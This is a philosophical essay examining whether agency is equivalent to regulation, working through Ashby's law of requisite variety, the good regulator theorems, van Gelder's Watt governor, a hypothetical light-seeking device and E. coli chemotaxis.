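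Whether this separation holds depends on which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau finds a counterexample to each of several possibilities. If a system only needs to depend on two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its motion depends on gravity and on the temperature that stretches the band. Requiring two independent *restoring* forces excludes that pendulum but includes one with a steel bob above a magnet. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other would exclude the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the blood. If the restoring forces have to be independent of the disturbances, no working regulator qualifies, because a regulator works by matching its restoring forces to the disturbances.

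Nagel's final version allows for this last problem by requiring independence except for the match that the system itself brings about. If someone disconnects a Watt governor from its engine, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the governor's arms. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, because once someone smashes the bowl, nothing matches the restoring force to the disturbance.

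This reply seems too quick. An unhitched governor still has arms that can take any angle, but a broken bowl leaves no restoring force to vary. So Nagel's condition can separate a governor from the simplest equilibrium systems. It works less well for a bath with the tap running and the plug out, an example Weinberger uses for another purpose. If someone opens the tap further, the water rises, and the extra pressure pushes water out faster until the outflow equals the inflow again. We can break the connection between depth and outflow while keeping both variables by replacing the drain with a pump, which could remove water at any rate whatever the depth. The bath therefore passes Nagel's test, although hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Weinberger's causal model of the bath closely parallels his model of the governor.

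The 1943 paper first divides behaviour into active and passive, which suggests another way to exclude pendulums. A pendulum's behaviour is passive because the energy that returns it to rest comes from the push that displaced it, whereas a heater's is active because it burns fuel. But the heat of the water moves the valve in a car's thermostat, so this test would exclude the valve too. Cameron could avoid this by counting the engine as part of the regulator, but that would conflict with his claim that the thermostat is the agent.

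Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's causal workings is enough to make it goal-directed. He thinks goal-directedness also requires value, and a pendulum's return to rest need not benefit anything. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls as any other would, but it is part of a goal-directed system because its rolling benefits the animal. Even if Bedau is wrong about value, causal independence is not enough to distinguish regulators from systems that merely settle into equilibrium. Cameron's definition of agency doesn't rely on causal independence alone, since it also requires that the change be *for* the entity that brings it about.

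### Regulation without an error signal

Sommerhoff's account also improves on the 1943 paper in its treatment of error signals. He agreed that we can describe an animal's goal-directed activity as reducing errors, but denied that the animal must therefore contain an error signal. He pointed out that engineers usually build goal-seeking machines around such signals, and that people often assume the nervous system must work the same way.

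Feedforward control shows that he was right. A feedforward system senses a disturbance and counteracts it before it changes the regulated state, and Weinberger mentions that the body regulates its temperature partly in this way. Suppose we move the heater's sensor outdoors and make the heater add 20 − *d* degrees. It adds 15 degrees on the mild day and 25 on the cold day, so the room is at exactly 20 °C on both days, although nothing measures the room's temperature or calculates an error.

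This heater's responses are directively correlated with the weather, but there is no loop. The weather affects the heater and the heater affects the room, but the room doesn't affect the heater. So regulation doesn't require a feedback loop, even though most familiar examples have one.

Feedforward's drawback is that it corrects only for the disturbances it senses. If someone opens a window and this would cool the room by 3 degrees without correction, the feedforward heater leaves the room at 17 °C. With the feedback heater, the temperature falls by only 0.3 degrees, because the loop responds to the room's temperature whatever has changed it.

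Cameron thinks that treating "negative feedback" and "regulation" as synonyms has confused discussion since 1943. We could make them synonyms by counting any information relevant to the goal as feedback, but he says this would make the terms less precise. He is right, because we would then have no word for what distinguishes the two heaters.

### Acting on the world

Cameron compares agency with only one kind of regulation, in which an entity acts on the world or changes its relation to it, as when a thirsty animal walks to a river. The philosopher Kenneth Sayre called this kind "heterotelic" in 1976. Cameron distinguishes it from regulation within an entity, as when the kidneys adjust the blood. He argues that living things need heterotelic regulation because their activity uses up energy and they have to get more from their surroundings.

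The distinction depends on what we count as the entity. A car's thermostat regulates water that is inside the car but outside the thermostat. Cameron himself says that the feedback mechanism controlling hormone levels in the blood meets his criteria for agency, though everything it does happens inside a body. Almost any internal regulation can therefore count as action on the world if we choose a small enough entity.

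### Regulated and programmed behaviour

Cameron also holds that behaviour is regulated, rather than merely programmed, only if some of the events that affect it are unpredictable for the system. Otherwise, he says, the system's constitution would already determine its behaviour. By "programmed" he means something close to the opposite of goal-directed, whereas for Mayr a program is what makes a process goal-directed.

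A heater on a timer is a simple example of programmed behaviour, since it comes on at six o'clock however warm the room is. Most animal behaviour is only partly programmed. Cameron's example is a lion, whose way of hunting owes much to inheritance and learning. But the lion can't predict that a particular zebra will be there, or exactly how it will dodge. A theorist who knew enough might be able to predict both, though Cameron requires only that the events be unpredictable for the lion.

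He presents this as part of Sommerhoff's condition, but independence and unpredictability are different. The sun sets whatever a thermostat does, so the evening chill is an independent disturbance, yet anyone with an almanac can predict when it will start. A thermostat doesn't predict anything, so every event is unpredictable for it in a trivial sense, just as gusts of wind are for a pendulum.

Good prediction is also a problem for Cameron's condition. On his view, a cat comes closer to being programmed as it gets better at predicting where mice will run, even though its behaviour becomes better suited to its goal.

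We can keep the contrast without mentioning prediction if we count behaviour as regulated when a different disturbance would have led to a suitably different response. The thermostat passes this test even on a night exactly as cold as forecast, and the timer fails. The cat passes however well it predicts. The test still doesn't exclude the pendulum, but it makes regulation depend on the range of disturbances a system could counter, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby tried to measure.

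## What a regulator must contain

Ashby measured what a regulator can do by comparing the variety of its responses with the variety of disturbances. The variety of something is the number of distinguishable states it can be in. He made the comparison using tables in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome.

Suppose a heater has three settings. Off adds nothing, low adds 4 degrees and high adds 8. Without heating, the room could be at any whole number of degrees from 8 to 19, depending on the weather. The bold entries mark one way of using the settings.

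| Unheated room (°C) | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12 | **16** |
| 9 | 9 | 13 | **17** |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | **18** |
| 11 | 11 | 15 | **19** |
| 12 | 12 | **16** | 20 |
| 13 | 13 | **17** | 21 |
| 14 | 14 | **18** | 22 |
| 15 | 15 | **19** | 23 |
| 16 | **16** | 20 | 24 |
| 17 | **17** | 21 | 25 |
| 18 | **18** | 22 | 26 |
| 19 | **19** | 23 | 27 |

### The law of requisite variety

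No number appears twice in any column, which means that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. Ashby's law of requisite variety depends on this assumption. The heater satisfies it because each setting adds the same number of degrees whatever the weather.

The rest is counting. There are 12 disturbances and only 3 settings, so at least one setting has to deal with 4 or more disturbances. (If each dealt with 3 or fewer, they would cover at most 9.) Since no column repeats a number, those 4 disturbances lead to 4 different outcomes. No way of using the settings can therefore leave fewer than 4 outcomes, and the bold entries leave exactly 4. In general:

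outcomes ≥ disturbances / responses

We can also state the law in bits, by taking logarithms to base 2. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way. Division becomes subtraction:

log₂(outcomes) ≥ log₂(disturbances) − log₂(responses)

For the heater, this gives 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or 4 outcomes. The heater would need 12 settings to hold the room at a single temperature in all 12 kinds of weather.

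Having enough responses does not guarantee success. If the 3 settings added 0, 20 and 40 degrees, no two kinds of weather could lead to the same temperature, so all 12 outcomes would remain. The law also covers only the number of outcomes, not whether they are good. Settings that added 0, 1 and 2 degrees could reduce the outcomes to 4, but these would be 10, 13, 16 and 19 °C, and the room would usually be cold.

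The assumption about columns fails when something other than the regulator absorbs disturbances. Cameron mentions that an organism behind a natural barrier may not need to look for shelter. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, allows for this by subtracting a further term, K, for buffering. If thick walls meant that the 12 kinds of weather produced only 6 unheated temperatures, K would be 1 bit, and 3 settings could leave as few as 2 outcomes.

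Cameron also gives a version for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, written H, which is the average uncertainty about something in bits. If D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, then:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

Here H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance. The derivation starts with H(E) ≥ H(E|R), which holds because learning the response cannot, on average, make us less certain of the outcome. The assumption about columns gives H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), and H(D|R) equals the right-hand side of the formula by the ordinary rules of probability.

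The middle term, H(R|D), is zero if the disturbance determines the response. If the heater picked its settings at random, H(R|D) would equal H(R), the two terms would cancel, and the temperature of the room would be at least as uncertain as the weather. So varied responses help only if they depend on the disturbances, as Sommerhoff's directive correlation also requires.

### Shannon's correction channel

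In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) recalls realising that his law was related to a theorem about communication by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The theorem gives the amount of noise that an additional channel can remove from a message.

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby 1956) explains that Shannon measured the information lost to noise by how uncertain the recipient still is about what the sender sent. Suppose someone sends equal numbers of 0s and 1s down a line, and one symbol in a hundred arrives wrong. The uncertainty is 0.081 bits per symbol, because the recipient doesn't know which symbols are wrong. Counting the wrong symbols would put the loss at only 1 per cent, but that method is unreliable. If someone cut the line and the recipient tossed a coin for each symbol, about half would be right although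 no information had arrived. An extra channel that can carry at least 0.081 bits per symbol can make errors as rare as anyone likes, though with some delay.

Ashby compares the regulator to the correction channel and the disturbances to noise. A heater with 3 settings can carry at most 1.58 bits per response, so it can remove at most 1.58 of the weather's 3.58 bits. The comparison is imperfect because Shannon proved that a suitable code always exists if the channel is large enough, but a regulator may have plenty of responses and none that suit its disturbances, like the heater that adds 0, 20 or 40 degrees.

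Ashby also points out that whether a signal is noise depends on what the receiver is interested in. If a wire carries both a conversation and irregular signals from an electronic component, the signals are noise to someone listening to the conversation, but the conversation is noise to an engineer studying the component. Similarly, whether a change is a disturbance depends on which state we take the regulator to be keeping steady.

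A regulator therefore needs information about disturbances, whether through feedback or feedforward. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow, in which a centre in the brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood gets colder. When icy air blows past the cow, however, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby consider correction by error inferior because it can't begin until an error has occurred.

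### From responses to representations

Cameron concludes from Ashby's law that an agent is viable only if the variety of its representations at least equals the variety of the states of the world relevant to it.

This doesn't follow, because the law is about responses, and the number a regulator needs depends on how many outcomes are acceptable. If any temperature from 16 °C to 19 °C will do, 3 responses are enough for 12 disturbances. The heater then only has to detect whether the unheated room would be below 12 °C, between 12 °C and 15 °C, or warmer, rather than distinguish all 12 disturbances.

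Most of an organism's goals allow this latitude. Ashby's example is a mouse escaping from a cat. The mouse can end up in many different postures, or even lose an ear, and still survive.

Cameron could reply that two states of the world are relevantly different only if they require different responses. The heater's 3 internal states would then match the 3 relevant states of the world. But this makes his claim true more or less by definition, and he no longer needs Ashby's law to support it.

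To use the law, he would have to assume that only one outcome is acceptable, that nothing buffers the disturbances, and that every response needs its own representation. The last assumption is the easiest to defend. If a regulator's internal state determines its response, the regulator must have at least as many internal states as responses. This doesn't show that those states are representations, but they would be on Cameron's definition if they tracked the disturbances.

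Even so, a regulator can do a lot with very few states by using them at different times. Many household thermostats can only be on or off, but they cope with all sorts of weather by varying how long the heat stays on. A thermostat that could switch once a minute would have 2⁶⁰ possible patterns of heating in an hour. Cameron says the law applies in time as well as space, so he could count these patterns instead of states. But he also says complex environments require complex representations, and a long pattern of switching on and off does not make either state complex.

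### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby wanted to show that, besides having enough responses, a regulator must be a model of what it regulates. An engineer designing a control system for an airport would then know that modelling the air traffic was not a waste of time.

They illustrate their account of regulation with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the wind, the light and the angle of the bird's flight. The system is everything that affects the shot except the hunter's brain, which is the regulator. The states of the system and the regulator together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

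The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator gives a single response to each state of the system. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that, in some state, a regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that they lead to different outcomes. If it gave the response with the rarer outcome less often and the other more often, the outcomes would be less evenly spread and their entropy would fall. So the regulator was not optimal.
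2. All the responses that an optimal regulator gives in a particular state must therefore lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of them and drop the rest without affecting the outcomes, and doing this for every state leaves one response for each.

In the table, the low setting warms the room to 16 °C when it would be 12 °C without heating. If the heater sometimes stayed off in that case, the room would sometimes be at 12 °C, which would add a fifth outcome.

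Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this mapping from states of the system to responses. The heater that follows the bold entries is a model of the weather because it assigns high to the four coldest cases, low to the next four and off to the rest. It doesn't contain a miniature weather system or predict anything. A regulator that always gives the same response is also a model if that response is best in every state.

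Conant and Ashby found no natural boundary between models and other things. Their examples include a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and a subway map that gets only the connections right. They acknowledged that someone could make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) object in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that the title of Conant and Ashby's paper is false even on the definition it uses, because the theorem covers only the *simplest* optimal regulators. They credit the point to earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth. Suppose a room has two identical radiators, and the heater chooses between them at random. The room always reaches the right temperature, but the response is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby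 admitted that such regulators exist and do just as well, but called them "unnecessarily complex".

Measuring success by entropy also has a problem, which is that a heater that kept the room at exactly 40 °C every day would count as optimal, even for someone who wants it at 20 °C, because the outcome would never vary. Conant and Ashby preferred entropy because it applies even to outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish caught in a trawl.

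The theorem's most serious limitation seems to be that it allows the response to depend on the system's state in any way. It leaves out the problem of finding out what that state is, which is where a model would be most useful. Conant and Ashby concluded that a successful and efficient brain has to learn by forming models of its environment. In their sense of "model", this requires only that the brain's responses depend on the state of the environment without pointless variation, which a set of reflexes could achieve.

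### The 2025 theorem

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers *every* good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. On their account, an agent has a model if an observer can interpret its states as beliefs about its environment, and those beliefs change in a reasonable way as the agent receives new information.

At each time step, the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's state then determine the environment's next state and what the agent senses. What the agent senses and its current state determine its next state. The observer also chooses a "good set" of all the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. Including both states lets the definition cover both a thermostat that regulates a room and an animal that regulates its own temperature.

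An agent is a good regulator if there is at least one combination of agent and environment states from which the two never leave the good set. This means the good set must have a non-empty subset that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues call such a subset a regulating set.

A simple thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by 1 degree per step when the heating is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heating on at 18 °C or below, turns it off at 20 °C or above, and leaves it alone otherwise. If the goal is to stay between 18 °C and 20 °C, these four combinations form a regulating set:

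| Heating now | Room now (°C) | Room next (°C) | Heating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 18 | 19 | On |
| On | 19 | 20 | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Off |
| Off | 19 | 18 | On |

The observer finds the thermostat's "beliefs" by listing the temperatures that occur with each of its states. The "belief" is that the room is at 18 °C or 19 °C when the thermostat is on, and at 19 °C or 20 °C when it is off.

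These beliefs change as they should. A thermostat that is on and believes the room is at 18 °C or 19 °C should expect 19 °C or 20 °C after one more step. If it then senses 20 °C, it turns off, and its new belief includes 20 °C. If it senses 19 °C, it stays on and again believes the room is at 18 °C or 19 °C. This belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues let agents forget information as long as they don't rule out anything the evidence leaves open.

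The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that satisfy three conditions:

- they change consistently with what it does and senses;
- they never include a possibility in which its goal is not met;
- at least one of its states has a belief that includes some possible state of the environment.

The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set grouped by the agent's states. The combination of agent and environment stays in the set exactly when the agent's next belief always includes the environment's next state.

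The theorem assumes that nothing happens by chance and that time moves in discrete steps. Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it to random systems. However, it does not require the agent to observe everything about its environment. They contrast this with a related 2025 result by Baltieri and colleagues, which requires the controller to observe fully whatever it controls. Few organisms can do this. That result is a version of the internal model principle, which control engineers have used since the 1970s. Roughly, the principle is that a controller can completely cancel a certain kind of disturbance only if it contains something that behaves like that disturbance. For instance, a heater with integral control can cancel a steady cold spell because its running total of past errors also stays steady once the error is zero.

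An observer applying the new theorem is free to choose which part of the world is the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. Suppose another observer thinks our thermostat's goal is to keep the room between 17 °C and 21 °C. The four combinations in the table are still a regulating set, but there is a larger one in which "on" goes with anything from 17 °C to 20 °C and "off" with anything from 18 °C to 21 °C. The second observer can therefore attribute vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

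Virgo and colleagues also accept that some models are trivial. By their definition, a doorstop that holds a door open is a good regulator. It has only one state, so the observer has to attribute to it a single, unchanging belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, unlike a detective's beliefs, which change with every clue. They don't offer a way to remove the trivial parts of an interpretation, and they don't think their theorem shows that engineers should always start by building a model.

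### Does a steam governor represent anything?

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that regulation doesn't require representation. His example was the Watt governor, with its spinning arms. As Cameron reports the argument, van Gelder explained the governor by dynamic coupling, in which the engine's speed and the angle of the arms continuously affect each other. Once we know how they do this, we can explain how the governor works without saying that anything in it stands for the speed. Van Gelder suggested that thinking might work the same way.

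Cameron agrees that the governor doesn't compute, and he doesn't believe brains do either. But he replies that van Gelder thinks of representation too narrowly, as manipulating symbols according to rules. Cameron relies on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who distinguished several kinds of representation. A traffic light represents who may go because drivers follow a convention. Tree rings represent the age of a tree to people who know how to read them. A state inside a thing can also represent something by what it does there, without anyone interpreting it.

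In Cameron's view, the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed because it varies with the speed and changes the supply of steam accordingly. Varying with the speed would not be enough on its own. Cameron points out that the position of a car's steering wheel varies with the angle of the front wheels, but drivers don't normally look at the steering wheel to see where they are going.

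The reply shows that representations need not be symbols, but it doesn't show that we need representations to explain the governor. Cameron comes close to conceding this. He says that agency depends on representation in the sense he has stipulated, and he allows in a footnote that cognitive science may not need representations. Van Gelder could accept everything Cameron says about the arms and still decline to use the word "representation".

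The word "representation" would be more useful if it helped us identify mistakes. Suppose rust holds the arms down while the engine races. Cameron can say that the governor misrepresents the engine as running slowly, which is why the valve stays open. A physical description of the rusty governor would predict the same behaviour without implying that anything had gone wrong. But Cameron uses the governor's normal function to determine what counts as a mistake, so his account of representation depends on his account of functions and goals.

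Delays are harder for Cameron to deal with. The governor's arms are heavy, so when the engine suddenly speeds up, their angle briefly still matches the old speed. Every governor does this, so it isn't a malfunction. Cameron admits that a fixed match between representations and what they represent may not explain an agent's continuous activity. An explanation by dynamic coupling covers the delay along with the rest of the governor's behavior.

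None of the theorems settles the dispute. Ashby's law implies that the arms need enough positions for the range of loads on the engine, which van Gelder has no reason to deny. The engine settles at a different speed for each load, so the governor is probably not optimal, and Conant and Ashby's theorem may not apply to it. If engineers replaced the governor with the simplest optimal regulator, the valve's position would be a function of the engine's state, but van Gelder could describe that relationship as coupling.

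The 2025 theorem is more relevant. If the governor keeps the engine within an acceptable range of speeds, and we divide time into steps, an observer can treat each angle of the arms as a belief about the speed. Unlike the doorstop's belief, this belief would change as the arms moved. But Virgo and colleagues derive such models from the coupling rather than using them to explain it. They suspect models and coupling are "two sides of the same coin", which would mean van Gelder and Cameron are describing the same facts in different ways.

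Cameron wants more than this because he is a realist about representations, and he can't get realism from a theorem in which the observer supplies the beliefs. His test is also stricter, since it excludes the doorstop, which has no internal state that varies with the door. His claim that the governor represents the engine's speed therefore has to rest on what the arms do, not on a general proof that regulators need models.

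## How agency is mapped onto regulation

Cameron thinks the governor's arms represent the engine's speed because of what they do in a system that acts, so he needs to explain what acting is. He starts with his amended version of Davidson's criterion, under which an entity is the agent of an act if some description of what it does makes the act "intentional for that entity".

Cameron defines agency, action and intentionality together and treats none as more basic than the others. An entity acts when it changes the world in a way that is for it, and its states have intentionality when they are about things that matter to it. A car's fuel gauge fails this test because its needle represents the petrol level to the driver, while the gauge itself does nothing about that level. Cameron allows that something could have states about its own world and never act on them, but he thinks we couldn't know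 this unless we had made the thing and could inspect its states.

### The five definitions

The criterion leaves open what an agent has to contain. Cameron fills this in with five definitions:

- An action is a change in the agent that causes a change in the world, where the change in the world is intentional for the agent.
- A perception is a change in the agent that the world causes and that is intentional for the agent.
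- A representation is a state of the agent that perception changes or maintains, so that the state is intentional for the agent.
- Cognitive processes are the causal links from perceptions to representations, among representations, and from representations to actions, which together further the agent's goals.
- Goals are the possible worlds that the cognitive processes pick out.

A possible world is a way everything could be. In these terms, the goal of a car's thermostat is the set of possible worlds in which the engine is at the right temperature.

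Each of these corresponds to something in a regulator:

| Agency | Regulator | Cruise control | Engine thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensing | The turning wheels change the sensor's signal | Hot water warms the valve |
| Representation | A state that varies with what the regulator senses | The signal for the car's speed | The position of the valve |
| Cognitive process | The link from that state to a response | The comparator finds the error and passes it to the throttle | The position of the valve determines the flow |
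| Action | The response | The throttle opens and the car speeds up | More water flows round the engine |
| Goal | The goal state | The car travels at 65 miles per hour | The engine stays at a steady temperature |

The table excludes some devices, such as a fuel gauge, which has no entry for action, and a heater on a timer, which has none for perception.

Cruise control stores the speed that the driver has set, but its goal is for the car to travel at that speed, not the stored number itself. Cameron thinks some agents represent their goals, as a guided missile does if it carries the coordinates of its target, but he doesn't require agents to do this, and the thermostat has no such record.

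Cognitive processes are defined as the ones that further the goals, and goals as whatever the cognitive processes pick out. The other definitions use "intentional for", which also depends on goals, so the whole set is circular. This need not be a fault. We can't define "buyer" without "seller", but we can still recognise a sale by seeing goods and money change hands.

Cameron needs something similar that we can observe without already knowing a system's goals, and regulation seems to provide it. We can disturb a system, see which state it keeps returning to, and call that state its goal. This test is too broad, since a marble in a bowl passes it, but it gives the definitions some content. Using it also means that Cameron relies on regulation before comparing it with agency.

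### A device that follows light and avoids sound

A thermostat is too simple to show the difference between a representation and a cognitive process, because the lifting of the valve has to serve as both. Cameron therefore designs a more complicated device on paper. It moves around a circular arena with sources of light and sound at the edge. One sensor measures the brightness and direction of a light, and another the loudness and direction of a sound. A part he calls the integrator combines these measurements and steers the device towards the light and away from the sound.

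Let *b* be the brightness of the light, *v* the loudness of the sound, and α and β their angles from the front of the device, with positive angles to its left. Imagine an arrow of length *b* pointing towards the light and an arrow of length *v* pointing away from the sound. Together they extend b cos α − v cos β forwards and b sin α − v sin β to the left. The device should turn through the angle θ, where:

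tan θ = (b sin α − v sin β)/(b cos α − v cos β)

Suppose a light of brightness 2 is at 30° and any sound comes from 90°. The formula becomes tan θ = (1 − v)/1.732. In silence, θ is 30°, so the device heads for the light. If the loudness is 1, θ is 0° and the device goes straight ahead. If the loudness is 2, θ is −30° and it veers to the right.

Brightness and loudness have no common unit, so the designer has to decide how loud a sound must be to count as much as a light of brightness 1. This decision determines how strongly the device avoids sound compared with how strongly it seeks light.

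As it moves, this device regulates its heading. The angle θ is the error between the direction it points and the direction it should point. In the last example, after the device turns through −30°, the light is at 60° and the sound at 120°, and the formula gives 0°. If someone then moves the lamp, θ changes and the device turns again. If the light and the sound come from the same direction and are equally strong, the arrows cancel. Cameron expects the device to stop either at such a balance point or against the wall.

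The formula is flawed because opposite directions have the same tangent. Suppose there is no sound and a light of brightness 2 is behind the device, at 150°. Then tan θ is 1/(−1.732), or −0.577, the same as in the earlier case where θ was −30°. The arctangent function on a calculator always gives an angle between −90° and 90°, so it gives −30° here too, and the device would drive directly away from the light. To get the right angle, the designer has to check the signs of the top and bottom of the fraction separately.

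### Two ways to build it

Cameron describes two versions of the integrator. In the mechanical version, the sensors exert forces on a linkage, which adds them, and the wheels turn until they line up with the combined force. In the digital version, a computer stores the angles and strengths as numbers, calculates θ from the formula, and turns the wheels by that amount. The computer could be a large shared machine elsewhere, connected by radio, that stores the numbers in different chips each time.

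The linkage's position and the computer's numbers are very different physically, but they fill the same role. Both vary with the light and the sound and cause the wheels to turn accordingly. Cameron's replacement test for functional isomorphism works well here, since an engineer could replace one integrator with the other.

However, the two versions match only at a certain level of detail. Suppose the device should turn 30° but its wheels slip and it turns only 15°. The mechanical version keeps turning because the wheels are not yet in line with the combined force. The digital version has already turned its wheels by the calculated amount, so it stays 15° off course until it takes new readings and calculates again. A digital version that used the arctangent without checking the signs would also go the wrong way whenever it should turn more than 90°, while the mechanical version would not.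 The two are therefore isomorphic only if "turns towards the light" is a full enough description of what they do.

The device's sound sensor produces one voltage that depends on the angle of the sound and another that depends on its power. Cameron takes these voltages to represent the sound's direction relative to the device, not the sound's place in the arena, because that place doesn't affect what the device does.

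### A faulty pitch filter

The device could hardly mistake a sound for a light, so Cameron makes a second version that can make mistakes. Blue light and low-pitched sound attract it, while red light and high-pitched sound repel it. A filter sorts the sounds into high and low.

Suppose a blue light of brightness 2 is at 30° and a high-pitched sound of loudness 2 is at 90°. The device should avoid the sound, so θ should be −30°, as before. But if a faulty filter registers the sound as low-pitched, the integrator adds the sound's arrow instead of subtracting it. Then tan θ is (1 + 2)/1.732, and θ is 60°. The device turns towards the sound, although the integrator has combined its inputs correctly. The original device couldn't make this mistake, because nothing in it varies with pitch.

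It is harder to explain why the faulty device makes a mistake when it signals "low" for a high-pitched sound. Someone who found the device and knew nothing about it might conclude that it liked high-pitched sounds. Cameron answers with Millikan's idea that a thing's normal function depends on its history. The designers connected the "low" signal to low-pitched sounds, so the signal misrepresents a high-pitched one.

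Cameron also thinks a test proposed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor gives the same answer. On a dark night, a horse might make someone think "cow", but only because cows cause that thought too. Cows would still cause the thought if horses never did. Fodor holds that a thought is about cows if its other causes depend on cows in this one-sided way. Cameron argues that misrepresentation depends on normal representation in the same way, because we can't define misrepresentation without referring to normal representation.

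But this is a point about definitions, and Fodor's test concerns causes. A filter stuck on "low" would give that signal for high-pitched sounds whether or not low-pitched sounds had ever caused it. So Fodor's test alone doesn't seem to show that a stuck filter misrepresents anything, and Cameron has to rely on the history of the design.

Some errors don't involve any fault. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. The philosopher Karen Neander argued that the frog does not misrepresent a thing that really is small, dark and moving, even if it isn't food. Cameron replies that, under another description, the frog has mistakenly represented the thing as food. If both descriptions are legitimate, the same state of a healthy frog is accurate under one and mistaken under the other.

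### How *E. coli* finds food

Cameron applies the same scheme to *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. Each cell has three or four, according to *Reassessing the Standard Chemotaxis Framework for Understanding Biased Migration in Helicobacter pylori* (2024). When the flagella rotate anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell in a fairly straight run. When some of them switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles.

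On Cameron's account, perception is the binding of an attractant, such as a nutrient, and the activation of three proteins. The level of these proteins is the representation, and a change in how the flagella rotate is the action.

Current biology supports this outline but differs in the details. *Diverse domain architectures of CheA histidine kinase* (2023) describes the pathway. Receptors on the cell control CheA, a protein that attaches phosphate groups to another protein, CheY. CheY with phosphate attached binds to the motors of the flagella and makes them rotate clockwise, so the cell tumbles. An attractant makes CheA less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell keeps swimming smoothly. The "level" that matters is therefore the amount of CheY with phosphate attached, and an attractant lowers it.

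Cameron's summary also leaves out memory. According to *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* (2025), *E. coli* navigates by comparing conditions over time. One part of the pathway senses conditions quickly, and another adapts more slowly, using two additional proteins that chemically alter the receptors. The receptors' altered state therefore reflects recent conditions, and the amount of phosphate on CheY depends on both past and present. That amount is closer to representing whether conditions are improving than how much food there is.

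This correction supports Cameron's five definitions. They allow representations to combine before they cause an action, as seems to happen in *E. coli*. They also allow an agent to perceive itself, since he counts the agent as part of the world. *Bacterial aerotaxis* (2026) describes an *E. coli* receptor, Aer, that senses the cell's own energy level.

In *E. coli*, CheY changes only the probability that the flagella will rotate clockwise. The cell doesn't calculate a direction, as the light-and-sound device does. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 1 in 10 chance of tumbling at each step when conditions are improving and a 1 in 2 chance when they are getting worse. Its runs will then last 10 steps on average in good directions and 2 in bad ones. If each tumble points it in a random direction, it will gradually move towards the food.

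Cameron says a theorist may describe the bacterium's goal as climbing a chemical gradient. Nothing in the bacterium represents nourishment, so a useless chemical that bound to the same receptors would attract it just as strongly. As with the frog, whether following that chemical would be a mistake depends on how we describe the goal.

*E. coli* therefore fits the table well, but this doesn't settle whether it acts. *Diverse domain architectures of CheA histidine kinase* attributes fast "decision making" to systems of this kind, but puts the phrase in quotation marks. We can't tell from the chemistry whether these systems literally make decisions.

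### From matching requirements to equivalence

Cameron argues that agency and regulation have functionally isomorphic requirements, so agency is "functionally equivalent to regulation" and the theorems of cybernetics apply to every agent.

This follows only if the list of requirements for agency is complete. An engine and a bonfire both need fuel, oxygen and something to ignite them, but a bonfire is not an engine, because an engine also needs parts that turn heat into motion. A critic who thinks that agency requires desires, or the ability to foresee outcomes, can accept every row of the table and still say that some rows are missing.

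"Equivalent" also combines two claims, that every agent is a regulator and that every regulator is an agent. Cameron needs only the first to apply Ashby's law to lions and drivers, and many of his opponents could accept it, since a driver who stops for petrol is keeping the car running despite a falling level of fuel. But he needs the second to show that thermostats are agents. Evidence about drivers doesn't support the second claim, which doesn't follow from the first.

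I turn now to whether Cameron found the match or built it in.

 

Suppose a bacterium sensed nothing and swam at random. It might still find more food than if it stayed still, so swimming would benefit it. If benefiting an entity is enough to make a change "for" it, this bacterium is an agent on the amended criterion. But it has no perceptions or representations, so it is not an agent on the five definitions. Cameron mentions bacteria and amoebae that behave at random with respect to their surroundings, and does not count this as purposeful action.

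The definitions therefore add to the criterion the requirement that what an entity does must depend on what it senses. Cameron could defend this requirement by saying that the random swimmer is only following a programme, but the contrast between programmed and regulated behaviour is already part of his theory of regulation. He also describes regulation in the vocabulary of agency, writing that it requires "perception" and "representation" of the world. Because he uses the same terms for agency and regulation, he was almost certain to find a match between them.

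This doesn't make the definitions wrong. Naturalists also changed a definition when they stopped classing whales as fish, and they were right to, because whales share far more with other mammals than the few features used to classify them. Cameron's classification would be justified in the same way if agents and regulators turned out to share important features beyond those in his definitions.

### Same role, same kind?

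Some kinds of thing, such as pumps, are defined by what they do, whatever their material or history. But a banknote must also have the right origin, so a forgery is still a forgery even if it passes through shops for years, doing everything a real note does. Cameron has to show that filling the right role is enough to make something an agent, as it is for pumps.

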